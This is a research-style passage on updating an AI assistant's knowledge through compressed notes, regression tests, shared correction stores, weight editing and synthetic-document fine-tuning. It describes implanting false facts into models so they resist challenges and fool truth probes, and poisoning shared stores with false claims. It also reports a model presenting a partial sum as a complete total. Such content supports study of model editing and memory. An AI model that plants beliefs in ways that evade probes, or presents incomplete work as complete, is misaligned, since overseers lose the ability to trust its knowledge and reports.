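Software often shortens stored text to save space. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens when the shortened version keeps a conclusion but loses the information behind it. In one problem, the model had to find the cost of seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, which is $46. A false remark that the pens came to $27 led it to answer $55. Kwon then reduced the conversation to a short note and started a new session in which the model saw only that note. The user told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong but didn't give the right figure.

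When the note kept the prices and quantities, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right total 99% of the time and Grok 4.3 did so every time. When it kept only the wrong total, neither model ever recovered the right one. Adding filler to make that note longer didn't help, so the difference came from the note's content.

Without the prices, the models couldn't calculate the total. When the note was empty, Llama and Grok both declined to answer. When it contained the old total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. Four OpenAI and Anthropic models still declined until Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do. GPT-5.4 then repeated the old total 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 85%.

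The *Chevron* record would have a similar problem if software shortened it to "*Chevron* is overruled, so courts decide for themselves." It would lose the date and conditions that keep the answers about 2010 and the 2005 decision correct. If a user later objected that the record was too broad, the assistant could not tell from it what the Court had written. Keeping the name of the overruling case would at least let staff look up the opinion, and keeping the opinion's key sentences would let the model check the objection itself.

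Letting a model condense the whole store into running notes is riskier. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on facts that changed during conversations. The model answered 92% of questions correctly with the full conversations in its context, but 77% with only its own notes, which it rewrote after each session and had to keep within 300 characters. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history was 24 times as long, and raising the limit on the notes by the same factor didn't improve accuracy. Separate records avoid this problem because updating one doesn't require rewriting the others.

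A shortened record can also look complete when it isn't. When Kwon's notes left out some of the purchases, Opus 4.8 added up the rest and presented the result as the full total in all 96 trials. After Kwon added a line stating how many of the original items remained, Opus 4.8 pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96. Llama 3.1 8B mostly ignored the line.

Checking a note before storing it doesn't depend on the model that reads it later. Kwon's software recalculated the total from each shortened note, compared it with the total from the full list, and caught all 456 incomplete notes. For the *Chevron* record, staff could have a model answer the five test questions from both the full and the shortened versions. If the answers differ, the shortened version has lost something important. This check is less certain than arithmetic, because the model may already know an answer that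 is missing from the record.

### Rerunning the same questions after each change

Rerunning every record's test questions after each change to the store is called *regression testing*, and it can reveal when a new record has affected an old answer. With five questions per record, a store of 10,000 records has 50,000 questions, which may be too many to rerun after every edit.

In a system that searches once per question, a new record can change an answer only if it changes the text that the model reads. The software can therefore rerun all 50,000 searches, which takes much less compute than generating answers, and ask the model only the questions whose retrieved text has changed. An agent that chooses its own searches needs broader tests.

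This shortcut doesn't work when the operator switches to a new language model, because any answer could change. A random sample can still detect widespread damage. If the new model gets 1% of the questions the assistant used to answer correctly wrong, a random sample of 300 of those questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it now gets wrong.

Model answers vary between runs, so one failure doesn't prove that a change caused it. If the assistant gets each of five questions right 90% of the time, it will get at least one wrong in 41% of runs. Staff should repeat failed questions before changing a record.

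Tests of a repair should also count the correct answers it breaks, which a test limited to known errors would miss. Jiang and colleagues had a small model check and repair the memory behind 1,711 answers. The repairs fixed 94 wrong answers but broke 44 correct ones, for a net improvement of 2.9 percentage points.

The expected answers need updating too, since a test with an outdated answer would reject a correct new record. Questions about the past need their own scoring rule. The scoring instructions in *PACMI* (2026) let an answer use an outdated memory as evidence about the past, but not present it as current. Under that rule, an answer that applied *Chevron* to 2010 would pass and one that applied it to 2026 would fail.

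### Who may write a record

Users often notice errors before staff do, but a user's correction may also be wrong. For example, a user who misread a news report about a bill might tell the assistant that Congress has restored *Chevron* deference.

Anyone who can write to a shared store can influence what the assistant tells every user, so operators should limit write access and log who made each change. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small test of filtering entries by the reputation of their source. With 10 correct facts and 40 distractors in the store, the model answered 13% of questions correctly. The filter let through all 10 correct facts and only two to four distractors, and accuracy rose to 100%. This method depends on reputation being a good guide to accuracy, which is more plausible for a few trained staff than for thousands of unknown users.

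A private record limits the damage from a false claim because it affects only the user who supplied it. This works well for facts the user knows best, such as their own address, but has two drawbacks for a claim about the law. If the claim is true, everyone else still gets the wrong answer. If it is false, the assistant may later repeat it to the user and appear to confirm it. Storing the claim as "The user reports that Congress has restored *Chevron* deference" makes clear that nobody has checked it.

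Keeping sources in the records can help a model resist false claims. When Kwon's notes contained the prices and quantities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 rejected every wrong total that a user confidently stated. However, the models could check each total by recalculating it from the notes, whereas a model can't tell from an old court opinion whether Congress has since changed the law.

Claims about public facts therefore need review before they become shared records. Staff can start with the reports that affect the most users or could cause the most harm. When several users make the same claim, staff have reason to check it sooner, but the repetition doesn't prove the claim is true, since the users may all have read the same article. In the *Chevron* case, a reviewer would look for an enacted law. If there is one, the reviewer replaces the record and adds the date the law took effect. If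 the bill has not passed, the shared record stays as it is, and the reviewer can correct the user's private record.

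## What weight edits and fine-tuning do to the model

An operator who holds a model's weights can change them instead of maintaining a store of corrections, and the assistant then needs no search or extra text. But every answer depends on the same weights, so a change meant to correct one fact can alter the model's answers about others. It can also alter how the model uses the documents it retrieves.

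### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME is the best-known method for editing a single fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early language model, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring one in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, recovered nearly half of the lost probability on average. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the network.

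ROME treats one matrix W in a feed-forward part as a lookup table. The input, or key k, represents the subject. The output, or value Wk, represents what the model recalls about it. An edit has three steps:

1. The software runs the model on the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text and averages the inputs to W. This gives the key k.
2. It adjusts the output, leaving the weights alone, until the model gives the new answer. This gives the new value v. A penalty discourages changes to how the model describes the subject in general.
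3. It changes W so that k now produces v:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the value required for the edit and the layer's current output. The matrix C summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it steers the change away from directions that are common in ordinary text. The update has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

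The formula also shows how an edit can affect other facts. For any other key x, the output changes by (v − Wk) × s, where

s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The value of s is 1 when the keys x and k are equal, which gives the edit its full effect, and 0 when they have nothing in common. If s is 0.05 for an unrelated fact, one edit barely affects that fact, but 1,000 similar edits in random directions would together shift it by about 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.6 times the full effect of a single edit.

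ROME needs a fact written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "*Chevron* deference", "has the status" and "overruled". The wildlife question doesn't mention *Chevron* deference, so it may not produce the edited key. The edit also isn't limited by date, so it could change answers about how courts applied *Chevron* in 2010. If staff used only "Chevron" as the subject, the edit could affect answers about the oil company.

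### Making many edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. It places the new keys side by side in a matrix K and the differences between the new and current values in a matrix R. The change to W is then

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

In this version, C also includes a factor that sets how strongly to protect old associations. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows small errors in all the new facts so that the old ones change less. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of the same objective that differ mainly in whether the new facts must be stored exactly.

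MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The first layer supplies a sixth of the needed change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about the same amount. MEMIT recomputes the keys after changing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in one batch, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the same edits one after another, the model gave the new answer to 21.0% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. MEMIT is less stable when edits are made over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the model gradually lost performance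 as MEMIT edits accumulated, although MEMIT performed better than ROME.

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricts the directions in which an edit can act. Let K₀ hold the keys of facts to protect. AlphaEdit multiplies the change Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that P K₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

and the protected keys produce the same values as before. For example, suppose keys have two dimensions and all the protected keys lie along the first. The edit can then use only the second. It can change the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) through its second component, but it can't change the value for (1, 0) at all.

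This guarantee is only approximate. Nobody can list every fact stored in a model, so AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It also treats a direction as free to edit if those facts use it only slightly. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.9% of CounterFact cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its score for leaving related facts unchanged was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

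### From standard tests to ordinary answers

Those high success rates depend partly on how researchers score an edit. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three standard question sets. For each model, they selected questions it had answered wrongly, edited in one correct answer at a time, and tested each edit before restoring the original weights.

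Six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors made by Llama-2-7b-chat, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%. The four methods that change the model's weights averaged 52%. GRACE and WISE, which add a separate memory and leave the original weights unchanged, did worst. The questions themselves explain little of the drop, since average success on CounterFact across three models also fell, from 96.5% with the usual scoring to 55.7% with ordinary answers.

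The table shows how Llama-3-8B's results changed as Yang and colleagues replaced parts of the usual test one at a time. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of targeted fine-tuning.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Adds task instructions to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Stops feeding the model the right answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
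| Judges the whole answer, with no credit for matching words | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Lets the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The third row removes *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer before it predicts the next one. A model answering a user's question doesn't get this help. For example, one edit makes Horacio Coppola the answer to a question about whom Grete Stern married. Under teacher forcing, a model that gets the first name wrong still receives "Horacio" before it predicts the surname.

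The largest drop came from letting the model finish its answer. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the expected answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the date of April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name over and over. Many edits therefore stored the fact without making the model answer properly.

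The scoring method can also change which editing method looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J. On CounterFact, MEMIT scored 86.6% and a retrieval method 80.0% when the model only had to rate the new answer above the old one. When it had to write an answer, MEMIT scored 46.2% and retrieval 50.5%. Searching the written text for the expected words also caused scoring errors. For example, the model's answer to a question about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked was marked correct because the model later mentioned that he was born in Rome.

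Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in a row without restoring the weights. Average success on QAEdit fell to about 9%. ROME and MEMIT corrected at most 0.2% of the errors. FT-M corrected 40% on average, but it also changed most unrelated answers. In a smaller test with MEMIT, each new batch of edits damaged the ones before it. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but it still corrected less than 30% of the errors. A similar collapse occurs over long streams of real updates in WikiBigEdit.

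### EtCon trains the model to use the edit

*EtCon* responds to these results by adding a second stage of training after the edit. In the first stage, the model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the software replaces the final answer with the new fact. Training on this text changes only a few feed-forward layers. It also stops raising a word's probability once that probability has risen by a set proportion, which limits how much one edit can change the model.

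In the second stage, the model generates several complete answers to each question, and reinforcement learning favors those that are correct, concise and consistent. This addresses the problem that teacher forcing hides, because during training the model continues from its own words.

After 1,000 edits in a row, Qwen2.5-7B answered 75.1% of the edited QAEdit questions correctly with EtCon and 14.6% with FT-M. Llama-3-8B answered 70.7% and 34.1% correctly. Both models scored about 63% on rephrased questions. Qwen's score on C-Eval, a broad exam, fell only from 79.5% to 78.5%, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 36.2% to 32.3% for Qwen and from 44.3% to 33.6% for Llama.

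The second stage accounts for most of the improvement. On zsRE, adding it to FT-M raised Llama's success rate from 16.6% to 62.9%, but applying it to the unedited model raised the rate only from 2.8% to 5.2%. When trained without the reward for concise answers, the model sometimes gave both the old fact and the new one. It often stated the right answer and then went back to the old one if the reward for consistency was left out.

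EtCon doesn't remove all the limits of editing. Success on zsRE fell from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000. On questions that required combining two facts, Qwen scored only 24.2%. The extra training in the second stage also couldn't repair a model that the first stage had ruined. After AlphaEdit reduced Qwen's QAEdit score to zero, the score stayed at zero.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning usually changes far more of the model than ROME does. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, reduces the amount of training by leaving the original matrix W fixed and learning two small matrices, B and A:

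W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so the adapter contains about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many as W. ROME's update has the same form with a rank of one. ROME calculates its update with a formula and normally applies it to one layer, whereas training finds B and A gradually, often for many layers.

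An operator who keeps the adapter in a separate file can undo a bad batch of corrections by removing the adapter, which restores the original model. Removing a single correction is harder because all the corrections in the batch share the adapter's weights.

### Training on synthetic documents

A model trained on one sentence about *Loper Bright* may learn to repeat the sentence without using the fact elsewhere. *Synthetic-document fine-tuning* instead trains the model on thousands of invented texts that state or imply the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started from a description of a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and revised them once.

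They trained rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per fact. Writing them cost about $80 per fact with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. At those prices, the documents for 1,000 corrections would cost between $16,000 and $80,000, not including training.

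Fewer documents can be enough, since the effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, training could repeat a small set many times without much loss. Variety in the documents mattered more than realism. Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Naming respected institutions in the documents made no clear difference.

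For *Chevron*, the documents could include briefs written under the new rule, court reports, exam answers about 2010 and explanations of why the 2005 decision generally stands. These would teach the model both the correction and its limits. Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether documents like these keep answers about the past correct.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with prompting and AlphaEdit on 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and kept the most effective one.

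Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used each fact without being asked about it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both usually led the model to use the fact in such tasks, except when the fact was absurd. AlphaEdit did poorly, partly because the researchers had to break each description into short statements with one subject and one object. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer statement makes the key less precise. A *Chevron* correction with dates and exceptions would be just as hard to break up.

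The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the facts. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text containing the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The models mostly kept facts they had learned from documents, except the absurd ones, but often dropped facts they had been given in a prompt. Giving Qwen3-32B more time to reason also had little effect on the facts it had learned from documents.

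A prompted fact resembles a retrieved correction because both are text in the context. A user who insists that *Chevron* is still good law might therefore persuade the assistant to abandon a correct record. But the test is harsher than most conversations, and the facts in it were false, so the arguments against them were sound. A correction record can also cite a supporting source.

Firmly held facts are a disadvantage when the training was wrong. If staff trained the model on thousands of documents stating that agencies now get no deference at all, it might be difficult to override that claim with a later record. The same problem would arise if Congress restored the old rule. Adding a prompt to a document-trained model did not reliably strengthen the fact, and when the fact was absurd, the prompt made the model less likely to follow it.

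Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. Simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones usually labeled the implanted falsehoods as true after either prompting or document training. A stricter classifier could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge, but it failed on the most plausible ones from document training, including every event set after the model's knowledge cutoff. A real event such as *Loper Bright* is probably closest to these plausible falsehoods, which suggests that document training could make the model represent it much as it represents other facts.

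Training on so many documents about one subject can also make the model bring it up too often. After training on documents about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this problem. So did opening each synthetic document with a marker that the model saw but didn't learn to write, which tied the subject to the marker. The model still mentioned the subject slightly more often than before the training.

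### When an edited subject appears in a document

Most editing tests use short questions without documents, but retrieved documents may name the edited subject. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, showed how much this can matter by making one edit at a time to GPT-J. One edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to New York.

On a standard test that asked about a different subject, such as the Louvre, the ROME edit did almost no harm. The model preferred the right answer to the edited one in 82.4% of cases before the edit and 79.5% after. When the edited statement appeared before the question, the share fell from 62.0% to 30.4%. When the question asked for another fact about the edited subject, such as the tower's color, it fell from 79.7% to 11.9%. MEMIT caused similar damage.

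The researchers traced much of this to attention heads that gave too much weight to the edited name. Limiting how much editing changed attention reduced the damage considerably, and edits still succeeded almost as often. GPT-J dates from 2021, and newer models may respond differently. But an operator who edits the *Chevron* rule and also retrieves opinions that name *Chevron* should test the edit and the retrieval together.

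### Judging documents after 1,000 edits

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tests whether editing many facts changes how a model handles documents about other facts. In the main experiments, Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, mostly using a careful LoRA setting or MEMIT, and then tested 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits mentioned. The original model had answered questions about all 174 correctly and confidently.

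For each fact, Anand gave the model a passage and compared the probabilities of two answers:

M = ln P(other answer) − ln P(remembered answer)

M is positive when the model gives the other answer a higher probability, and is about 2.2 when that answer is nine times as likely. Some passages agreed with the model's memory. Others gave the other answer as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. The question, passage and answers were the same before and after editing.

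The average of M was a poor summary because some facts moved toward the passage while others moved away. The spread of the scores was more informative. For plain false claims, it shrank by 36% after the LoRA edits and 38% after MEMIT, so the model distinguished less between cases.

A smaller spread wouldn't matter if the model's strongest preferences were still the most reliable. Anand ranked the decisions by strength of preference and calculated the error rate for the top 1%, the top 2% and so on. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. This measure matters to an operator who lets the assistant answer only when its preference is strong and sends the rest to staff. Among the quarter of decisions with the strongest preferences, errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

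| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU score | Perplexity | Increase in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise the same size as an edit | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 careful LoRA edits | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The LoRA model's MMLU score did not change, but its AURC rose about twenty times as much as the matched-noise model's.

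The random noise shows whether any change of similar size would have the same effect, and the severe version shows what general damage does. A run without edits reproduced the original results exactly, so the measurement didn't cause the change. Anand also trained a more aggressive LoRA on shuffled answers. After 100 edits, it shrank the spread about as much as the real edits did, so Anand treated the aggressive version's result as a side effect of the training and left it out of the main results.

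The LoRA result is weaker evidence of specific damage than the unchanged MMLU score suggests. Perplexity nearly tripled, and severe noise that produced a similar perplexity raised AURC about four-fifths as much. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, so the test probably used 400 questions, too few to detect a small loss. MEMIT provides stronger evidence that editing does specific damage, because it raised perplexity only slightly but raised AURC almost as much as LoRA did.

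Anand then tested the models with retrieval. The search returned the same three passages to every version of the model: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The original model answered 103 of the 174 questions correctly (59.2%), compared with 82 (47.1%) after the LoRA edits and 79 (45.4%) after MEMIT. Since the passages were identical, the difference must come from how the models used them.

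LoRA generally moved the model toward its remembered answer, while MEMIT moved it slightly toward the passage. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, an operator can't correct them with one fixed instruction to trust documents more or less.

The retrieval test was unusually hard because every question came with two bad passages. The results may also depend on the edits, which came mainly from CounterFact and replaced true facts with false ones. On zsRE, AURC rose by 0.074, but only 66 test facts remained. The effect also appeared on Mistral-7B, where it ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits. The experiments don't show whether a few corrections, or synthetic-document training on a much larger model, would do similar harm.

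AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral all reduced the model to about the level of guessing on MMLU, although the edited facts still passed their own tests. With AlphaEdit, the score ranged from 24.5% to 51.75% depending on the order of the edits, and was higher with larger batches. Anand estimated the knowledge to protect from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit. But *EtCon* also found that AlphaEdit collapsed on a Qwen model after 1,000 edits.

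### Combining edits with retrieval

An operator might correct the most common errors by editing the weights and use retrieval for the rest. Anand's results suggest that this could make retrieval less reliable for facts that nobody edited. Uptake measurements made on the original model would then no longer apply to the edited one.

Suppose 5% of users' questions concern the edited facts, and editing raises accuracy on them by 50 percentage points, which raises overall accuracy by 2.5 points. Suppose also that retrieval returns conflicting documents for another 30% of questions, and editing lowers accuracy on those by 12 points, about the loss that Anand measured for LoRA. That lowers overall accuracy by 3.6 points, so the assistant gets worse overall. If retrieval returns conflicting documents for only 10% of questions, the loss is 1.2 points and editing still helps.

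After any change to the weights, staff should repeat their tests with conflicting documents on facts that nobody edited. For the *Chevron* assistant, these could concern other overruled doctrines. Neither the *Chevron* questions alone nor a general exam such as MMLU would reveal the damage.

### The best case for changing the weights

Changing the weights avoids retrieval's most basic failure, in which the search doesn't find the record or an agent never looks for it. A fact in the weights is available while the model plans, when the context is full, and on a device with no connection to the record store.

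The results of Slocum and colleagues support this case more strongly for document training than for ROME or AlphaEdit. Prompted models also used the facts in indirect tasks, but the prompt was always present, whereas a retrieved record is present only when the search finds it. *Loper Bright* is a good candidate because it affects a great deal of legal work, including requests that never mention *Chevron*. A shop's returns policy is a poor candidate because customers ask about it directly and the shop may change it next month.

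Training a correction into the weights also saves money if many conversations need it, because the correction then takes up no context. Reading a 250-token record for each of 80,000 questions adds up to 20 million tokens, as many as the synthetic documents for one fact contain. Training on a token costs more than reading one, so training breaks even only after more than 80,000 questions. The operator must also repeat the training for each new model, while a written record works with all of them.

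Some operators who rent a model can use this approach too. Slocum and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through the company's fine-tuning service, using invented conversations because the service didn't accept plain documents. The largest model learned the facts best.

Newer designs may make edits easier to contain. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a built-in memory that looks up stored embeddings by short word sequences. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes only those embeddings. It writes the fact in several wordings, works out what the memory would have to supply for each, and limits how much it changes the embeddings for word sequences that appear in many other texts.

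On CounterFact, EngramEdit succeeded on 99.5% of edited prompts and 97.0% of paraphrases. Its score for leaving other facts unchanged was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. An edited embedding has an effect only when its word sequence appears in the text, so an edit tied to "*Chevron* deference" may not affect the answer to a question about a wildlife agency. Retrieved opinions would contain those words and so would trigger the edit, but standard editing scores don't measure how it would affect the model's reading of them. An operator would need to run a test like Anand's before combining editing with retrieval.

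## Retrieval, editing and fine-tuning tested on the same updates

An operator choosing between storing corrections and changing the weights needs tests that apply both approaches to the same updates. Few exist, partly because many researchers who study weight editing leave retrieval out. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) both exclude it on the grounds that it isn't "genuine parameter editing". Existing comparisons reach different conclusions about which approach works best, partly because their retrieval systems searched very different collections.

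### Half a million updates from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a benchmark called WikiBigEdit from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They compared copies of the database from February to July 2024 and had language models turn the new and changed facts into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They then updated five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in eight chronological batches.

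For retrieval, the software stored each question with its answer and used an embedding of the question as the key. It added the two closest pairs to the context for every test question. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter on each batch in turn. In a second version, they merged the result with the earlier weights:

W_merged = 0.75 × W_before + 0.25 × W_trained

The model therefore keeps only a quarter of the change from each batch. The table shows average scores for the five models across the eight batches.

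| Test | No update | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored question | 45% | 97% | 53% | 63% |
| Rephrased question | 43% | 84% | 47% | 58% |
| Question in a persona's voice, such as a pirate's | 38% | 73% | 39% | 53% |
| Question combining two updates | 40% | 49% | 37% | 47% |
| Similar fact that should not change | 45% | 54% | 38% | 56% |

These averages come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives lower figures for retrieval on rephrased questions (79%) and personas (66%). The scores before any update are surprisingly high, given that the paper describes 82% of the questions as unsolved. The scoring may give credit for partly right answers, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves.

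The weight editors did far worse. ROME and MEMIT, which write facts directly into a few layers, ruined Llama 2 within the first few hundred updates. WISE keeps the original weights and trains separate copies of a weight matrix, which the model uses when a question seems to match an edit. It avoided the collapse, but within 10,000 updates, about 2% of the benchmark, Llama 2's accuracy had fallen back to its starting level.

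Ordinary fine-tuning worked reasonably well for the first 100,000 updates and then declined. Merging was slower to add new facts but lost very few of the earlier ones, and it overtook ordinary fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates. By the end, merging nearly matched retrieval on questions combining two updates. It took almost no longer to answer than the unmodified model, while retrieval took up to twice as long.

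Retrieval's accuracy on rephrased versions of older questions also fell with each new batch, because more entries in the store resembled the question without applying to it. On questions combining two updates, the search usually missed at least one of the facts. Even when it found both, the models did little better than with only the first.

### A store with no competing documents

WikiBigEdit's store contained only updates, each keyed by its own test question. The search had an exact match for every stored question, so the 97% result is weak evidence of how retrieval handles questions that aren't in the store. The store also had no old articles that contradicted the updates.

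The benchmark therefore tests how well retrieval matches questions to corrections and how a growing store affects it. It does not test whether a correction can outrank stale documents, or whether the model follows the correction when both are in the context. Many of the updates also added a fact instead of replacing one, which reduces conflict with what the model learned in training. In the *Chevron* example, the equivalent test would search only a separate index of corrections and put no old opinions in the context.

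### Medical updates among older studies

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval in a more crowded collection. Each update states whether one cancer treatment works better than, worse than or about as well as another for a given disease, stage of treatment and outcome. The main experiments used 283 updates from 2025 onward and five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Before the updates, the models chose the right one of the three answers about 35% of the time, close to chance.

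The retrieval collection started with abstracts of earlier studies, and the software added each new abstract as its update arrived. The search therefore had to find each new abstract among many others about the same diseases and drugs. The table shows the average change from each model's original score, in percentage points. SEEKR is a form of fine-tuning that also retrains the model on some earlier updates. For the last column, the researchers skipped the search and put the correct finding in the prompt.

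| Test | Keyword retrieval | MEMIT | SEEKR | Finding supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | +11 | +21 | +64 | +60 |
| Rephrased question | −1 | +12 | +51 | +53 |
| Treatments named in reverse order | 0 | −5 | +27 | +16 |
| Written comparison | +1 | −59 | −1 | +20 |
| Treatment recommendation | 0 | −19 | 0 | +34 |

Fine-tuning did much better than retrieval on the first three tests, the opposite of the result in WikiBigEdit. But giving the models the finding directly worked about as well as fine-tuning on the first two tests and much better on the last two. The models could use a correction when it was stated, so most of retrieval's poor performance came from what the search returned.

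Keyword search put the right abstract in its top three for 40% of the original questions. When the researchers supplied that abstract themselves, accuracy rose by 28 points. The expected gain from retrieval is therefore about 0.40 × 28 ≈ 11 points, which matches the measured gain. For rephrased questions, the same calculation gives 0.49 × 19 ≈ 9 points, but accuracy didn't improve. Missed searches can't fully explain the lack of improvement, and the remaining cause is unclear.

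The recommendation test resembles the question about the wildlife agency. Its questions included the disease and the stage of treatment but not the two treatments that the update compared. Keyword search never found the right abstract for these questions, and embedding search found it 3% of the time. Letting the model write its own queries and search again helped little. The model often found the wrong trial for the right disease, or misread which treatment had done better.

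Thede, Atri and colleagues also tested the search on a collection containing only the new abstracts. The search improved substantially, which shows that competing documents caused much of the difficulty, but accuracy on rephrased questions stayed close to its original level.

Even a store of corrections alone can fail on reworded questions. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and adds examples of stored edits to the prompt. It gained 51 points on the original questions but nothing on rephrased ones. The researchers suggest that its lookup responded only to the original wording, much like the 0.9 threshold in the *Chevron* example. WikiBigEdit's simple top-2 search did far better on rephrased questions, so results for one retrieval system may not apply to another.

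The form of the correction mattered too. The short finding raised accuracy on the original questions by 60 points, about twice as much as the full abstract. But when the question named the treatments in reverse order, the abstract raised accuracy more, by 23 points compared with 16 for the short finding. A record that states the finding and quotes the key evidence might have both advantages, but the study didn't test this.

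Fine-tuning with SEEKR lost much of its advantage over time. On the original and reworded questions together, its gain was about 51 points for the newest updates and 30 for earlier ones. MEMOIR, a recent editor that writes to a separate memory inside the model, gained about 47 points on the newest updates but only 17 on earlier ones. SEEKR also lowered one medical model's score on unrelated questions by 21 points, while the other four models' scores changed by about a point or less.

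### Questions about the past

A store of recent facts can make a model's answers about earlier periods worse. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) used Wikipedia to collect facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025, such as who was the world's richest person, along with the date of each change. They asked models about this period and about events before 2024, which the models might already know. The table shows the share of exact answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

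| Method | Before 2024 | One recent fact | Facts from several dates | Facts about several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| ROME | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| WISE | 47% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

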